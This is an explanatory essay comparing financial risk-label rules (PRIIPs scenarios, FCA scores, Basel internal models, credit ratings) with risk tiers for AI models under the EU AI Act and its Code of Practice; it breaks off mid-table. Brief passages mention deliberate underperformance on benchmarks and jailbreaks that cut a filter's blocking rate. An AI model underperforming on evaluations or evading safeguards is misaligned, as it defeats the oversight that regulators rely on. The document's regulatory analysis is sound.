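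Critics noticed the problem within a year. Better Finance (2018), an investors' group, quoted a critic who called the projected returns "little more than a projection of historic returns". The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which oversee banking, insurance and financial markets, agreed that the scenarios could be too positive after good years. The ESAs' *Final Report following joint consultation paper concerning amendments to the PRIIPs KID* (2019) recommended a warning that "actual returns could be lower", although some respondents had pointed out that investors rarely heed warnings. The ESAs had also proposed showing past performance next to the scenarios, but many respondents objected that an unusually good period would then make the product look too good in both.

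### How the EU revised the scenarios

The ESAs' *Draft Final Report following consultation on draft regulatory technical standards* (2020) describes a test of the method on 775 funds, which compared the scenarios investors would have seen in the past with the returns five years later. Returns should have been worse than the unfavorable scenario 10% of the time and better than the favorable one 10% of the time, but they were worse in 20.1% of cases and better in 29.0%. The scenarios tended to be too optimistic after markets had risen and too pessimistic after they had fallen.

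It was also unstable. For the MSCI World index of global shares, the moderate five-year scenario was a loss of 14% on 23 March 2020, near the bottom of the pandemic crash. Three weeks later it was a gain of 7%, though the outlook for the next five years could hardly have changed that much in that time.

The ESAs considered setting one growth rate for each type of asset, but funds of the same type differ too much. In a group of 19 similar funds, five-year growth ranged from −50% to 300%. Estimates based on dividends were costly to produce and only partly removed the influence of the market cycle. For ordinary funds, the ESAs eventually proposed using at least ten years of actual results instead of a model. The worst, average and best returns over the recommended holding period would become the three scenarios. The unfavorable scenario would also include recent losses, even if the holding period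 had not yet ended.

In the ESAs' tests, returns fell outside the new method's scenarios about as often as they should, with 8.1% below the unfavorable scenario and 10.7% above the favorable one. That is a big improvement, but the comparison is not quite fair. Only 65 funds had enough history for the new test, and the 15 years it covered contain only three five-year periods that don't overlap.

The new method did not fully solve the problem of sudden crashes either. On 23 March 2020 the MSCI World index was at 76% of its level a year earlier. The old method's unfavorable scenario had been 90%. The ESAs wrote that the new method did not have this flaw, but in their own figures its unfavorable scenario was 85%, still nine points too optimistic.

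The ESAs issued the final report in February 2021, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue final report on amendments to the PRIIPs KID* (2021). The European Commission (2021) then revised the rules, explaining that the scenarios should not give an overly positive outlook. According to Investment Week's *PRIIPs*, the revised rules use at least ten years of history for most funds and base the unfavorable scenario on the worst result in that period.

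### When UK firms must change a calculated score

In interim rules (FCA, 2022), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority replaced the scenarios with a written account of what could help or harm returns. The rules also required firms to raise a product's risk indicator if the calculated one was likely to mislead investors.

The permanent replacement covers what the UK calls consumer composite investments. The FCA's *Supporting informed decision making* (2025) sets out the final rules, which firms have been able to use since April 2026 and must follow from June 2027. Investors will see a graph of up to ten years of past performance and a risk and return score from 1 to 10. The score still depends on volatility, but it is now measured over ten years instead of five to better reflect the long term.

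A longer period makes the score steadier and slower. The fund whose weekly standard deviation rose from 1.2% to 2.2% would reach a score of 6 after about two years if the calculation covered five years of returns. With ten, it would take almost four. The FCA partly makes up for this by requiring firms to use their judgement. The FCA's *DISC 5.6 Adjusting the initial risk and return score* (2026) sets out when a firm must change the calculated score and when it may:

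| Situation | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| The score could lead investors to underestimate the risk | Must raise it |
| Investors may struggle to get their money out, or the assets are hard to sell | Must add 1, unless the score is already 9 or more |
| Investors could lose more than they put in | Must give a score of 10 |
| The score probably overstates the risk | May lower it cautiously, and must record why |
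| At least 90% of the investment is protected in all market conditions | May lower it further, if the result is still fair |

Some products start with a score of 9 or above, regardless of their measured volatility. The FCA's *DISC 5.5 Products with a pre-set initial risk and return score* (2026) lists derivatives and venture capital trusts among them. Venture capital trusts invest in young companies, which often fail, and the FCA did not want a stable price history to hide that risk.

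Many firms and other respondents objected that adjustments would be subjective, so similar products could get different scores. Some also thought that firms would be tempted to lower scores inappropriately. The FCA replied that firms are best placed to know a product's unusual risks. That is true, but firms also profit from selling the product. The rule reduces this conflict of interest by making increases compulsory and decreases optional, though the firm still decides whether its own score is misleading.

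The FCA says a firm may lower a fund's score if, for example, the calculation period included "extreme market anomalies". But while a crash may be unusual, it is also the best evidence of what a fund can lose. A firm that discounts it could give its fund the same reassuring label it would have had before the crash.

### What carries over to AI tiers

These rules were not written for AI, so they offer only a limited analogy for risk tiers. The performance scenarios were supposed to project future performance, but they took their growth rate from the same kind of five-year record as the risk label. A projection computed from recent data can therefore have the same lag it was meant to correct. The risk modeler Tony Hughes objects to the phrase "forward-looking data" for a similar reason. He argues that true data can only be historical and that a forecast is the output of a model. He describes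 a bank that treated a vendor's modeled aircraft prices as facts and, after the pandemic, underestimated the risk in its aviation loans.

A forecast of AI capabilities can lag in the same way. Suppose time horizons doubled every seven months for a year and a half, and then every four months for half a year. A developer that averaged growth over the whole two years would get a doubling time of about 5.9 months and expect horizons to grow about fourfold in the next year. At the new pace, they would grow eightfold.

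The EU's remedy, a longer history, would make this error worse. A longer history works for markets because good and bad years partly offset each other over a decade. AI capabilities have mostly increased, and older data would pull the estimate further toward the slower pace. A shorter period would reflect the change sooner, but it would include fewer models and make the estimate noisier.

CESR's rule of using the highest of several estimates is easier to apply to AI models. A developer could place a model in the higher of its measured and projected tiers, so a late measurement could not override a well-founded warning. Who made the projection would matter a great deal, as with the UK score.

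The comparison with funds fails because AI risk estimates can't be checked against a similar record of outcomes. Funds have frequent prices, which record the gains and losses that investors care about. The ESAs could therefore run more than 36,000 checks on past projections and find that returns fell below the unfavorable scenario twice as often as they should have. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. A regulator could discover that developers' forecasts of hacking scores were too low and still not know whether their estimates of the danger were wrong by a factor of two or a hundred.

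## Banks' own risk models and credit ratings

Investment funds have to calculate their risk labels with a formula that regulators wrote, but large banks have more freedom. Under the Basel rules, international standards that each country turns into law, a bank can use standard risk weights or, if its supervisor approves, its own estimates of how risky its loans are. The result determines how much capital the bank needs, meaning shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks generally find capital more expensive than borrowing, so they gain when their own models show less risk. Colliard, in a working paper for the European Central Bank, writes that internal models are meant to make capital requirements more accurate but may also give banks a reason to choose their models strategically.

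### How one estimate changes the capital for a loan

Under the standard approach, a loan to a company without a credit rating has a risk weight of 100%, and the bank needs capital of at least 8% of the weighted amount. A €1 million unsecured loan therefore requires at least €80,000 of capital, whether the company is very safe or close to failing.

A bank that uses its own models estimates the probability that the company will default within a year (*PD*). In the simpler version of this approach, regulators fix the other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose. The capital needed for each euro lent is

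*K* = *LGD* × [N((G(*PD*) + √*R* × G(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − *PD*] × *M*

Here N turns a point on the normal distribution into a probability, and G does the reverse. *R* reflects how strongly companies tend to default together, and the rules set it between 12% and 24%. The N term is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand should be worse. *LGD* is the share of the loan the bank loses in a default, and *M* adjusts for the length of the loan.

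With a *PD* of 1%, the default rate in the very bad year is 14%. The bank subtracts the 1% it expects in an ordinary year, because it covers that loss separately. It multiplies the remaining 13% by 45%, the loss that Basel II (the 2007 version of the rules) assumed for such loans, and then by 1.26 for a loan of two and a half years. The result is 7.4%. Other estimates give these requirements for the same €1 million loan:

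| Estimated chance of default within a year | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 2% | €91,900 |
| 1% | €73,900 |
| 0.5% | €55,700 |
| 0.25% | €39,600 |
| 0.1% | €23,700 |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a company's chance of defaulting within a year from 1% to 0.5% needs about a quarter less capital for its loan to that company. The company will probably not default that year under either estimate, so its survival would hardly help a supervisor decide which estimate was right.

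### When banks rate the same borrowers

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) tested consistency by asking 32 large banks to rate a common list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. The analysis mostly used each bank's ratings of borrowers it had lent to. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. For example, one bank might put two companies' chances of default at 0.2% and 0.4%, while another might put them at 0.5% and 1%.

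To show the effect, the Committee assumed that every bank had a capital ratio of 10% and replaced each bank's risk weights with the group median. The ratio would stay within one percentage point of 10% at 22 of the 32 banks. The largest changes would be a fall of 2.2 points at one bank and a rise of 1.8 points at another. These figures assume that banks treat their other loans to governments, banks and companies the same way as those on the list, which covered less than 10% of the average bank's corporate lending.

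The Committee estimated that up to three quarters of the differences between banks' average risk weights came from real differences in what the banks owned. Banks disagreed most about governments, which seldom default and so provide little data. For many governments, the middle half of banks' estimates of the loss after a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Some banks also gave lower default probabilities to borrowers from their own region.

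The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2016) compared estimated with actual defaults at 35 banks, because comparing banks with one another can't show which of them is right. It covered mortgages, credit cards and loans to small businesses. Actual defaults averaged between 87% and 97% of the estimates, depending on the type of loan, so the banks as a group were slightly too cautious. But individual banks varied widely, from less than half the defaults they had estimated to more than one and a half times as many. Few of the banks supplied more than five years of data, so a bank whose region had no recession in that time could look too cautious when it wasn't.

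### Do the errors favor the banks?

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) offers a way to separate honest error from self-interest in banks' risk estimates. When Germany introduced Basel II, 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study adopted their own risk models, which supervisors approved one loan portfolio at a time. During the transition, these banks estimated default probabilities for all the portfolios, but the estimates affected capital requirements only in the approved ones. The same company could have a loan in an approved portfolio at one bank and a loan in an unapproved portfolio at another.

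Banks' estimates of a company's chance of default were 22% to 29% lower when they were used to set required capital, which reduced that capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. Both banks being compared were estimating the same company's chance of default in the same year, so their estimates should have been similar on average.

Behn and colleagues also calculated what the banks would have needed if they had used actual default rates:

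| Loans, grouped by estimated risk | Capital per €100 lent, using banks' estimates | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In total, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans. The gap was largest for the loans that looked safest, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital.

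The data run to 2012 and include a recession, so bad luck could explain some of the missed defaults, but not why the same banks' estimates lacked this bias where they had no effect on capital requirements. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose estimates did affect capital requirements, which suggests they knew about the risk. And for the same company in the same year, banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates.

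Part of this bias could arise without dishonesty. Suppose five banks honestly assess a company whose true chance of default is 1%, and their estimates are 0.6%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.2% and 1.4%. The bank that estimates 0.6% can offer the cheapest loan, so it wins the business and its estimate goes into the official records, which would then understate the risk. This explanation fits the findings that banks didn't lower their estimates for existing customers and that the bias was worse in loans made after the reform. It fits less well with the pattern for banks short of capital. Either way, the banks had too little capital for the risk.

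Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in US data from 2010 to 2013, with banks that had less capital reporting lower risk. They used syndicated loans, which several banks share, so they could compare estimates by 15 banks for the same loan at the same time. Estimates of a loan's default probability from a bank with little capital and one with a lot could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted amount of a typical loan by a third.

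The pattern remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, and it was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. Both findings count against the explanation that some banks are just more optimistic and therefore also keep less capital. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital, so the incentive for them was weaker than it would later become.

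Neither study is evidence of fraud, and Behn and colleagues say theirs is not about outright manipulation. A loan officer who leaves out a vague worry about a company's management breaks no obvious rule, but if thousands do so, the bank's risk estimates will be too low.

### What standard weights miss

Standard weights have their own bias, toward riskier borrowers. A bank must hold €80,000 of capital for a €1 million loan whether the company has a 0.1% or a 2% chance of default. With accurate models, it would need almost four times as much capital for the riskier company as for the safer one. The riskier company will pay more interest, so under standard weights a bank that wants the best return on its capital has a reason to prefer it. Critics made this objection to the first Basel rules, from 1988, which had only fixed weights.

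The Basel Committee's results partly support this defense. Banks that rank borrowers similarly are probably detecting real differences in risk, and the average default estimates for households and small businesses were close to actual default rates. German banks with their own models also expanded lending most to the companies they rated safest, as regulators had hoped, but they understated risk most on these loans.

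So the models seem better for ranking loans than for calculating how much capital the whole portfolio needs. Even the Institute of International Finance (2016), which represents large banks, told the Basel Committee that it supported the goal of reducing variation in risk weights. Behn and colleagues argue that simpler rules with less discretion may work better when supervisors can't easily detect misreporting.

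Models also gave the biggest banks an advantage, because only those banks could afford to build them and get them approved. Some banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. After the reform, German banks that used their own models increased lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't.

### Counting the days when losses exceed the forecast

Supervisors can check some models against outcomes, a method called backtesting. It works best for trading, where a bank learns its gains and losses every day. Each day the bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate forecast should fail two or three times. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the results into three zones, each with a multiplier that the bank applies to its modeled risk:

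| Zone | Days when the loss exceeded the forecast | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Yellow ("amber" in the current rules) | 5 | 1.70 |
| | 6 | 1.76 |
| | 7 | 1.83 |
| | 8 | 1.88 |
| | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

A bank with seven such days would need about 22% more capital for its modeled trading risk (1.83/1.50). In the red zone, the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model. A single trading desk that fails more than 12 times has to go back to the standard approach.

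The yellow zone exists because even 250 outcomes can't reliably separate good models from bad ones. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities:

| How often losses really exceed the forecast | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days (accurate model) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% of days | 44% | 53% | 3% |
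| 3% of days | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5% of days | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

A model that fails twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of a green result, which weakens the penalty. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank that understates all its risk figures by 12% will lose more than it forecast on 2% of days. Its average multiplier would rise by 9%, from about 1.53 to 1.66, so it would still need about 4% less capital than an honest bank. The Committee chose the multipliers to cancel out the error implied by a given number of failures, but a bank that understates its risk will often be lucky and have fewer failures. The supervisor's power to forbid the model may therefore deter banks more than the multiplier does.

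### A limit on how much models can save

The output floor requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard approach would give, whether or not anyone has detected a problem with the bank's models. If the standard figure is €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, its minimum capital rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

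The floor limits the gain from understating risk but does not remove it. If accurate models would give €90 billion and the bank reports €75 billion, a floor of €72.5 billion has no effect. A bank with unusually safe loans may have to use €72.5 billion even if €60 billion is correct. Once at the floor, it could replace a loan to a safe company with a loan to a risky one that has the same standard weight and need no extra capital, which is the problem that models were meant to solve. WSBI-ESBG (2016), which represents savings banks, told the Basel Committee that standard weights have major drawbacks as the basis for a floor. Its members had an interest in a lower floor, but the objection is sound because flaws in the standard weights carry over to the floor.

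Countries agreed on the 72.5% floor in 2017 but have adopted it at very different speeds. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes the implementation as fragmented.

| Jurisdiction | Output floor |
|---|---|
| Australia | 72.5% since January 2023 |
| Canada | Reached 67.5%; in February 2025 the regulator postponed further increases indefinitely |
| European Union | Began at 50% in January 2025; 55% in 2026, with 72.5% scheduled for 2030 |
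| United Kingdom | Scheduled to begin at 60% in January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030 |
| United States | Regulators proposed a 72.5% floor in July 2023 but had not adopted it by the end of 2025 |

The United States already had a stricter limit. Since the 2008 financial crisis, US law has required large banks with approved models to also meet their minimum capital ratios under the standard approach, so they can't use their models to hold less capital than that approach requires.

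### Ratings that the borrower pays for

A credit rating is a judgement about how likely a borrower is to repay. Agencies such as Moody's and S&P use past data but also assess the borrower's prospects, so a rating resembles a projected tier more than a measured one. Investors originally paid for ratings, but since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid.

Moody's began to charge issuers for ratings in 1970 and S&P did so in 1974, which made it possible to measure how charging issuers affects ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began to charge them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

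Inflated ratings did the most damage in mortgage securities before 2008. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). The downgrades alone don't prove that Moody's was trying to please its customers, because a model built in good faith on years of rising house prices would also have failed. The findings of Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) are harder to explain as honest error. The paper examined 916 securities backed by pools of debt and found that a leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger share of the pool than its own model supported. The securities for which it exceeded the model's figure by the most later had the worst downgrades.

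Issuers can also get an inflated rating from honest agencies by choosing among them. If three agencies make independent errors, typically of one notch (one step on the rating scale), the highest of their ratings will be about 0.85 notches too high on average.

Concern for their reputation should keep agencies from inflating ratings fairly well for ordinary corporate bonds, since a rating that investors don't trust is worth nothing to an issuer. Thousands of companies issue these bonds, no single fee matters much, and investors can see over the years whether low-rated companies default more often. This restraint was weaker for mortgage securities, which were newer and more complex, and a few large banks brought the agencies much of that business. It is also weaker when competition cuts the future profits that a good reputation protects. Becker and Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition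 Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), found that as the smaller agency Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well.

Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks, is a harder case for the reputation argument. Many of these loans have private ratings that only the investors involved can see, and US insurers can use these ratings to determine how much capital they need. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the US state regulators' body, compared about a hundred private ratings with its own analysts' assessments and found that the private ratings were between two and three notches higher on average. It withdrew a report on the comparison in 2025, saying that it needed to clarify the analysis. The analysts could also have been too strict, and only defaults over many years will show which assessments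 were more accurate. Investors, like borrowers, may welcome a generous rating because it reduces the capital they need, so having investors pay for ratings instead of borrowers would not remove the conflict of interest.

### Applying bank supervision to AI developers

None of these bank studies discusses AI, so any lesson for AI tiers is an inference. The most useful lesson is probably how to detect bias. Regulators could ask several developers to assess the same models, including one another's public models, using the same thresholds. If each developer placed its own model in a lower tier than its competitors did, that would suggest bias even if nobody knew the correct tier. Regulators could also check whether a developer's estimates are lower when those estimates can trigger safeguards than when they can't, as Behn and colleagues did with loans.

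Agreement on rankings, which the banks had, would be less useful for AI, because a model's safeguards depend on whether it is past the threshold for a higher tier. Three evaluators could all rank model A above model B and still disagree about whether either is past that threshold. They would need to agree on each model's level of risk as well as on the order.

Backtesting is much harder to apply to AI risk tiers. A bank's trading model produces 250 outcomes a year. A developer that assigned tiers in four areas of risk to five models a year would make 20 decisions a year and need more than 12 years to reach 250. Most of those decisions would never have a clear outcome. If a developer puts a model in a high tier and nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have worked or the model may have been harmless.

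Regulators could backtest forecasts of more frequent outcomes, such as benchmark scores. Suppose a developer publishes ranges for 50 future scores and claims that each has a 90% chance of containing the result. If the claim is right, about five results should fall outside their ranges. A regulator that investigates when ten or more do will wrongly suspect an accurate forecaster about 2% of the time. It will catch a forecaster whose ranges are right only 80% of the time in slightly more than half of cases. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but errors in benchmark forecasts rarely are, so an honest developer could still look like a bad forecaster.

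An output floor doesn't require data on outcomes, so it is easier to adapt to AI. A standard test could set the lowest tier that a developer may assign. But the bank floor relies on a standard approach that regulators have revised for decades. The evidence on credit ratings is a reason for caution about letting developers choose their evaluators, since S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay, without anyone having to ask for a better grade. A regulator could remove both the direct payment and the chance to shop around by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on all developers.

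## Rules that combine measurement and projection

The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose AI models into those with systemic risk and those without. Systemic risk is specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact on the EU market. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

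The European Commission's *Article 51* page places a model in the higher risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities", as established with technical tools, including benchmarks. The article also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training compute is therefore a proxy for the capability test that is available sooner.

### Compute as an early proxy

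The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) favor compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. A developer can estimate it from the planned architecture and training data or from the planned hardware use. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days.

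Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the part of the Act's preamble on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, the rule exists because developers plan training well ahead and allocate computing power upfront. A company that commits its chips in January to a run ending in May would therefore have to give notice by mid-February at the latest, months before anyone could test the finished model.

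The Commission's guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It can overstate a model's abilities, as with the guidelines' example of a chess program that took 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train but can do nothing else. It can also understate them, because better training methods produce the same ability with less computation. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, and the presumption would no longer cover it.

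The Act has a remedy for each error. A developer can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the higher group. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include the model's results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence. The Commission can change the 10<sup>25</sup> figure as algorithms and hardware improve.

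A projection puts the model in the higher group unless the developer shows that it doesn't belong there. This reduces the developer's incentive to be slow or vague, since doing nothing leaves the developer with the stricter duties. The system is weaker for dangerous models below the compute threshold, because the Commission has to notice the danger and show that the model belongs in the higher group.

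### Benchmarks for the same decision

The Act doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or what score counts. Its preamble states only that thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and systemic risk (European Commission, *Recital 111*). In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published six outside studies on how to classify models. The studies don't represent the Commission's position, but two describe in some detail how benchmarks could be used for this.

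Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining several general benchmarks into one score and comparing it with a reference model's score. The benchmark weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. They cite earlier work in which three such combinations captured 97% of the variation.

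An invented example with four benchmarks shows how the comparison works:

| Benchmark | Weight | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.3 | 70 | 75 |
| Science | 0.3 | 50 | 60 |
| Mathematics | 0.2 | 75 | 65 |
| Programming | 0.2 | 90 | 90 |
| **Weighted score** | | **69** | **71.5** |

The new model would count as having high-impact capabilities even though it is worse at mathematics. Testing could stop after a model does badly on one benchmark, to save money. Hobbhahn and colleagues also want measures against developers who underperform on purpose, and they want the benchmarks, thresholds and testing methods updated every six months.

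The update is hard because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If the reference model stays the same (Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, from 2024, as their example), nearly every new model will eventually pass it. If the reference advances with the frontier, a model could leave the higher group because its competitors improved, even though it could help someone make a weapon just as well as before. A relative standard works for identifying the models that deserve the most attention, but not for deciding which ones are dangerous.

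In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model can be behind the frontier in general ability and still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. He proposes adding a second trigger, based on benchmarks of specific harmful behavior. The more expensive safety tests would apply only to models above some level of capability or meant for high-risk uses. He accepts that safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks and that skilled attackers may get around whatever a fixed test checks, so he also wants experts to probe the models.

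Vanschoren is also concerned about false alarms, because classifying too many models as systemic would burden small companies most. Classifying too few would leave serious dangers without safeguards. His two triggers catch more of the dangerous models than one trigger would, but each adds its own false alarms.

### Tiers and forecasts in the Code of Practice

Two groups are too few to determine a model's safeguards. The finer tiers come from a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories, so they have to show compliance another way.

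Measure 4.1 of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* requires a company to define tiers for each major risk in terms of what a model can do. The company can also add other factors, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, which keeps the company from running out of tiers as its models become more dangerous.

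A company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin because the model may become more capable after the test, the test may have understated its ability, and the safeguards may fail. An earlier example covered the first two possibilities by multiplying the measured time horizon by 3. Safeguard failures need a separate allowance because they can increase risk even when the model's capabilities stay the same. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a new jailbreak reduces that to 90%, ten times as many get through.

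The margin also has to reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, which gives developers a reason to keep records of their errors. A developer whose last three tests each missed a third of what outsiders later found should use a larger margin than one whose tests proved accurate.

Under Measure 1.1, the company also estimates, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, it might estimate a 20% chance by June, 50% by October and 80% by the following March.

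The forecast matters because Measure 4.2 requires a company to act if the risk from a model is unacceptable, or if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that it soon will be. The code doesn't attach a probability to that phrase. With the forecast above, one company might act in time for June because it considers a 20% chance reasonably foreseeable, while another waits until the chance reaches 80% in March. Both could claim to follow the code, though their safeguards would be nine months apart. A common probability threshold for action would fix this more easily than a common forecast.

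The deadlines require companies to do this work early. A company must have its framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Because it has two weeks to send the notice, it has at most six weeks to prepare the framework after learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. If release is six months away, the company must prepare its tiers, planned safeguards and forecasts long before it has the final test results.

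Before each release, companies must also report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, they must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold, and how their models may change over the next six months. They must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only convenient answers. After release, they must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

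The main weakness is that each company still defines its own tiers. Even measurable tiers may not be comparable, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's different numbers for AI research showed. The AI Office can at least see the unredacted frameworks side by side. It has also had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, when the Commission could begin to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

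#### Pooling the forecasts

The code lets companies base their estimates on forecasts made jointly with other developers. On 27 March 2026, the signatories' taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, discussed anonymized, pooled forecasts. Anonymity would make it easier for a company to give an honest date, since competitors couldn't tell whose plans they were reading.

Pooling companies' forecasts should reduce error, though probably not by much. If five forecasts each had a typical error of six months and the errors were unrelated, their average would have a typical error of 2.7 months. But companies share training methods and watch the same benchmarks, so their errors are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the average would have a typical error of 4.6 months.

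The average can also hide the earliest forecast, which is what a regulator most needs to know. If five companies expect to reach a tier in 6, 10, 12, 14 and 18 months, the average is 12 months, but the first dangerous model is expected in 6. The pooled result should therefore include the full spread of forecasts. The AI Office would not have to rely on the pooled result alone, because it also receives each company's forecast with that company's framework.

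It is unclear how far this idea has progressed. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the meeting of 17 July 2026 without mentioning forecasts. At the meeting, the AI Office explained how usage data can supplement pre-release tests. It also said that companies should invoke "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. These clauses allow a company to accept more risk when a competitor releases something unsafe, so restricting them limits one way a careless competitor could weaken everyone's tiers.

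### From a planned model to a released one

The Oxford memo on risk tiers, by Caputo and colleagues, treats a tier as something that developers revise throughout a model's life. The EU rules follow a similar sequence:

| Stage | Oxford memo | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A provisional tier, from planned compute, data and architecture | Notice when the developer knows it will cross the compute line; forecasts of the next tier |
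| During training | Tests of partly trained versions | Short tests at points the developer chooses, such as a given amount of compute |
| Before release | New tests, a revised tier, then safeguards and another test | A full assessment against the tiers, with a safety margin |
| After release | A review when tools or threats change | Continuous monitoring, with a new assessment if the argument for safety fails |

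The provisional tier, which triggers protection of the weights, doesn't have to be very accurate, because tests during training can correct it. If a partly trained model is already better than expected, the developer knows that the provisional tier may be too low. These tests don't show what the finished model will do, since tools and extra computing time add to its abilities later. If a developer tests each time the compute used has grown fourfold, with the last test at the end of the run, the two tests before it come after about 6% and 25% of the computation. That leaves three quarters of the run without a check, or three months of a four-month run at a steady pace. Tests at fixed dates would avoid this gap.

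After pretraining, the developer tests the model again and combines the results with what it knows about likely improvements and attackers. It can then change the tier.

The memo by Caputo and colleagues and the EU code differ on whether safeguards can lower a model's tier. The memo defines tiers by expected harm, so effective safeguards can move a model down. The code bases tiers mainly on capability, so a well-guarded model stays in its tier and the safeguards only make the risk acceptable. The EU approach is safer if someone steals the weights, because the tier still reflects what the thief could do. The memo's approach better reflects the current danger to the public, but the tier would have to change whenever someone found a new jailbreak.

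A developer can also use expected harm to choose safeguards by cost, an approach the memo calls a risk budget. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of causing serious harm and the limit is 2%. One safeguard removes 30% of the risk for $1 million, and another removes 40% of what is left for $3 million. Neither is enough alone, but together they reduce the chance to about 1.7% (4% × 0.7 × 0.6). A regulator could instead require certain safeguards in each tier. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while the science is immature or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk. Requiring safeguards by tier seems more realistic at present, because hardly anyone can tell whether a safeguard removes 30% of a risk or 3%.

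Reviews are hardest to keep up after release, because a company may have dozens of released models and new tools appear all the time. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping similar models and testing one from each group. If ten models used about the same compute and data, a new harness might improve all of them by a similar amount. Nobody has established that it would, so the developer would also need a way to detect incidents involving the models it didn't test.

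### How three companies use tests, forecasts and judgement

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use both methods, but a forecast has different consequences at each company:

| Company | What tests do | What a forecast can do | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
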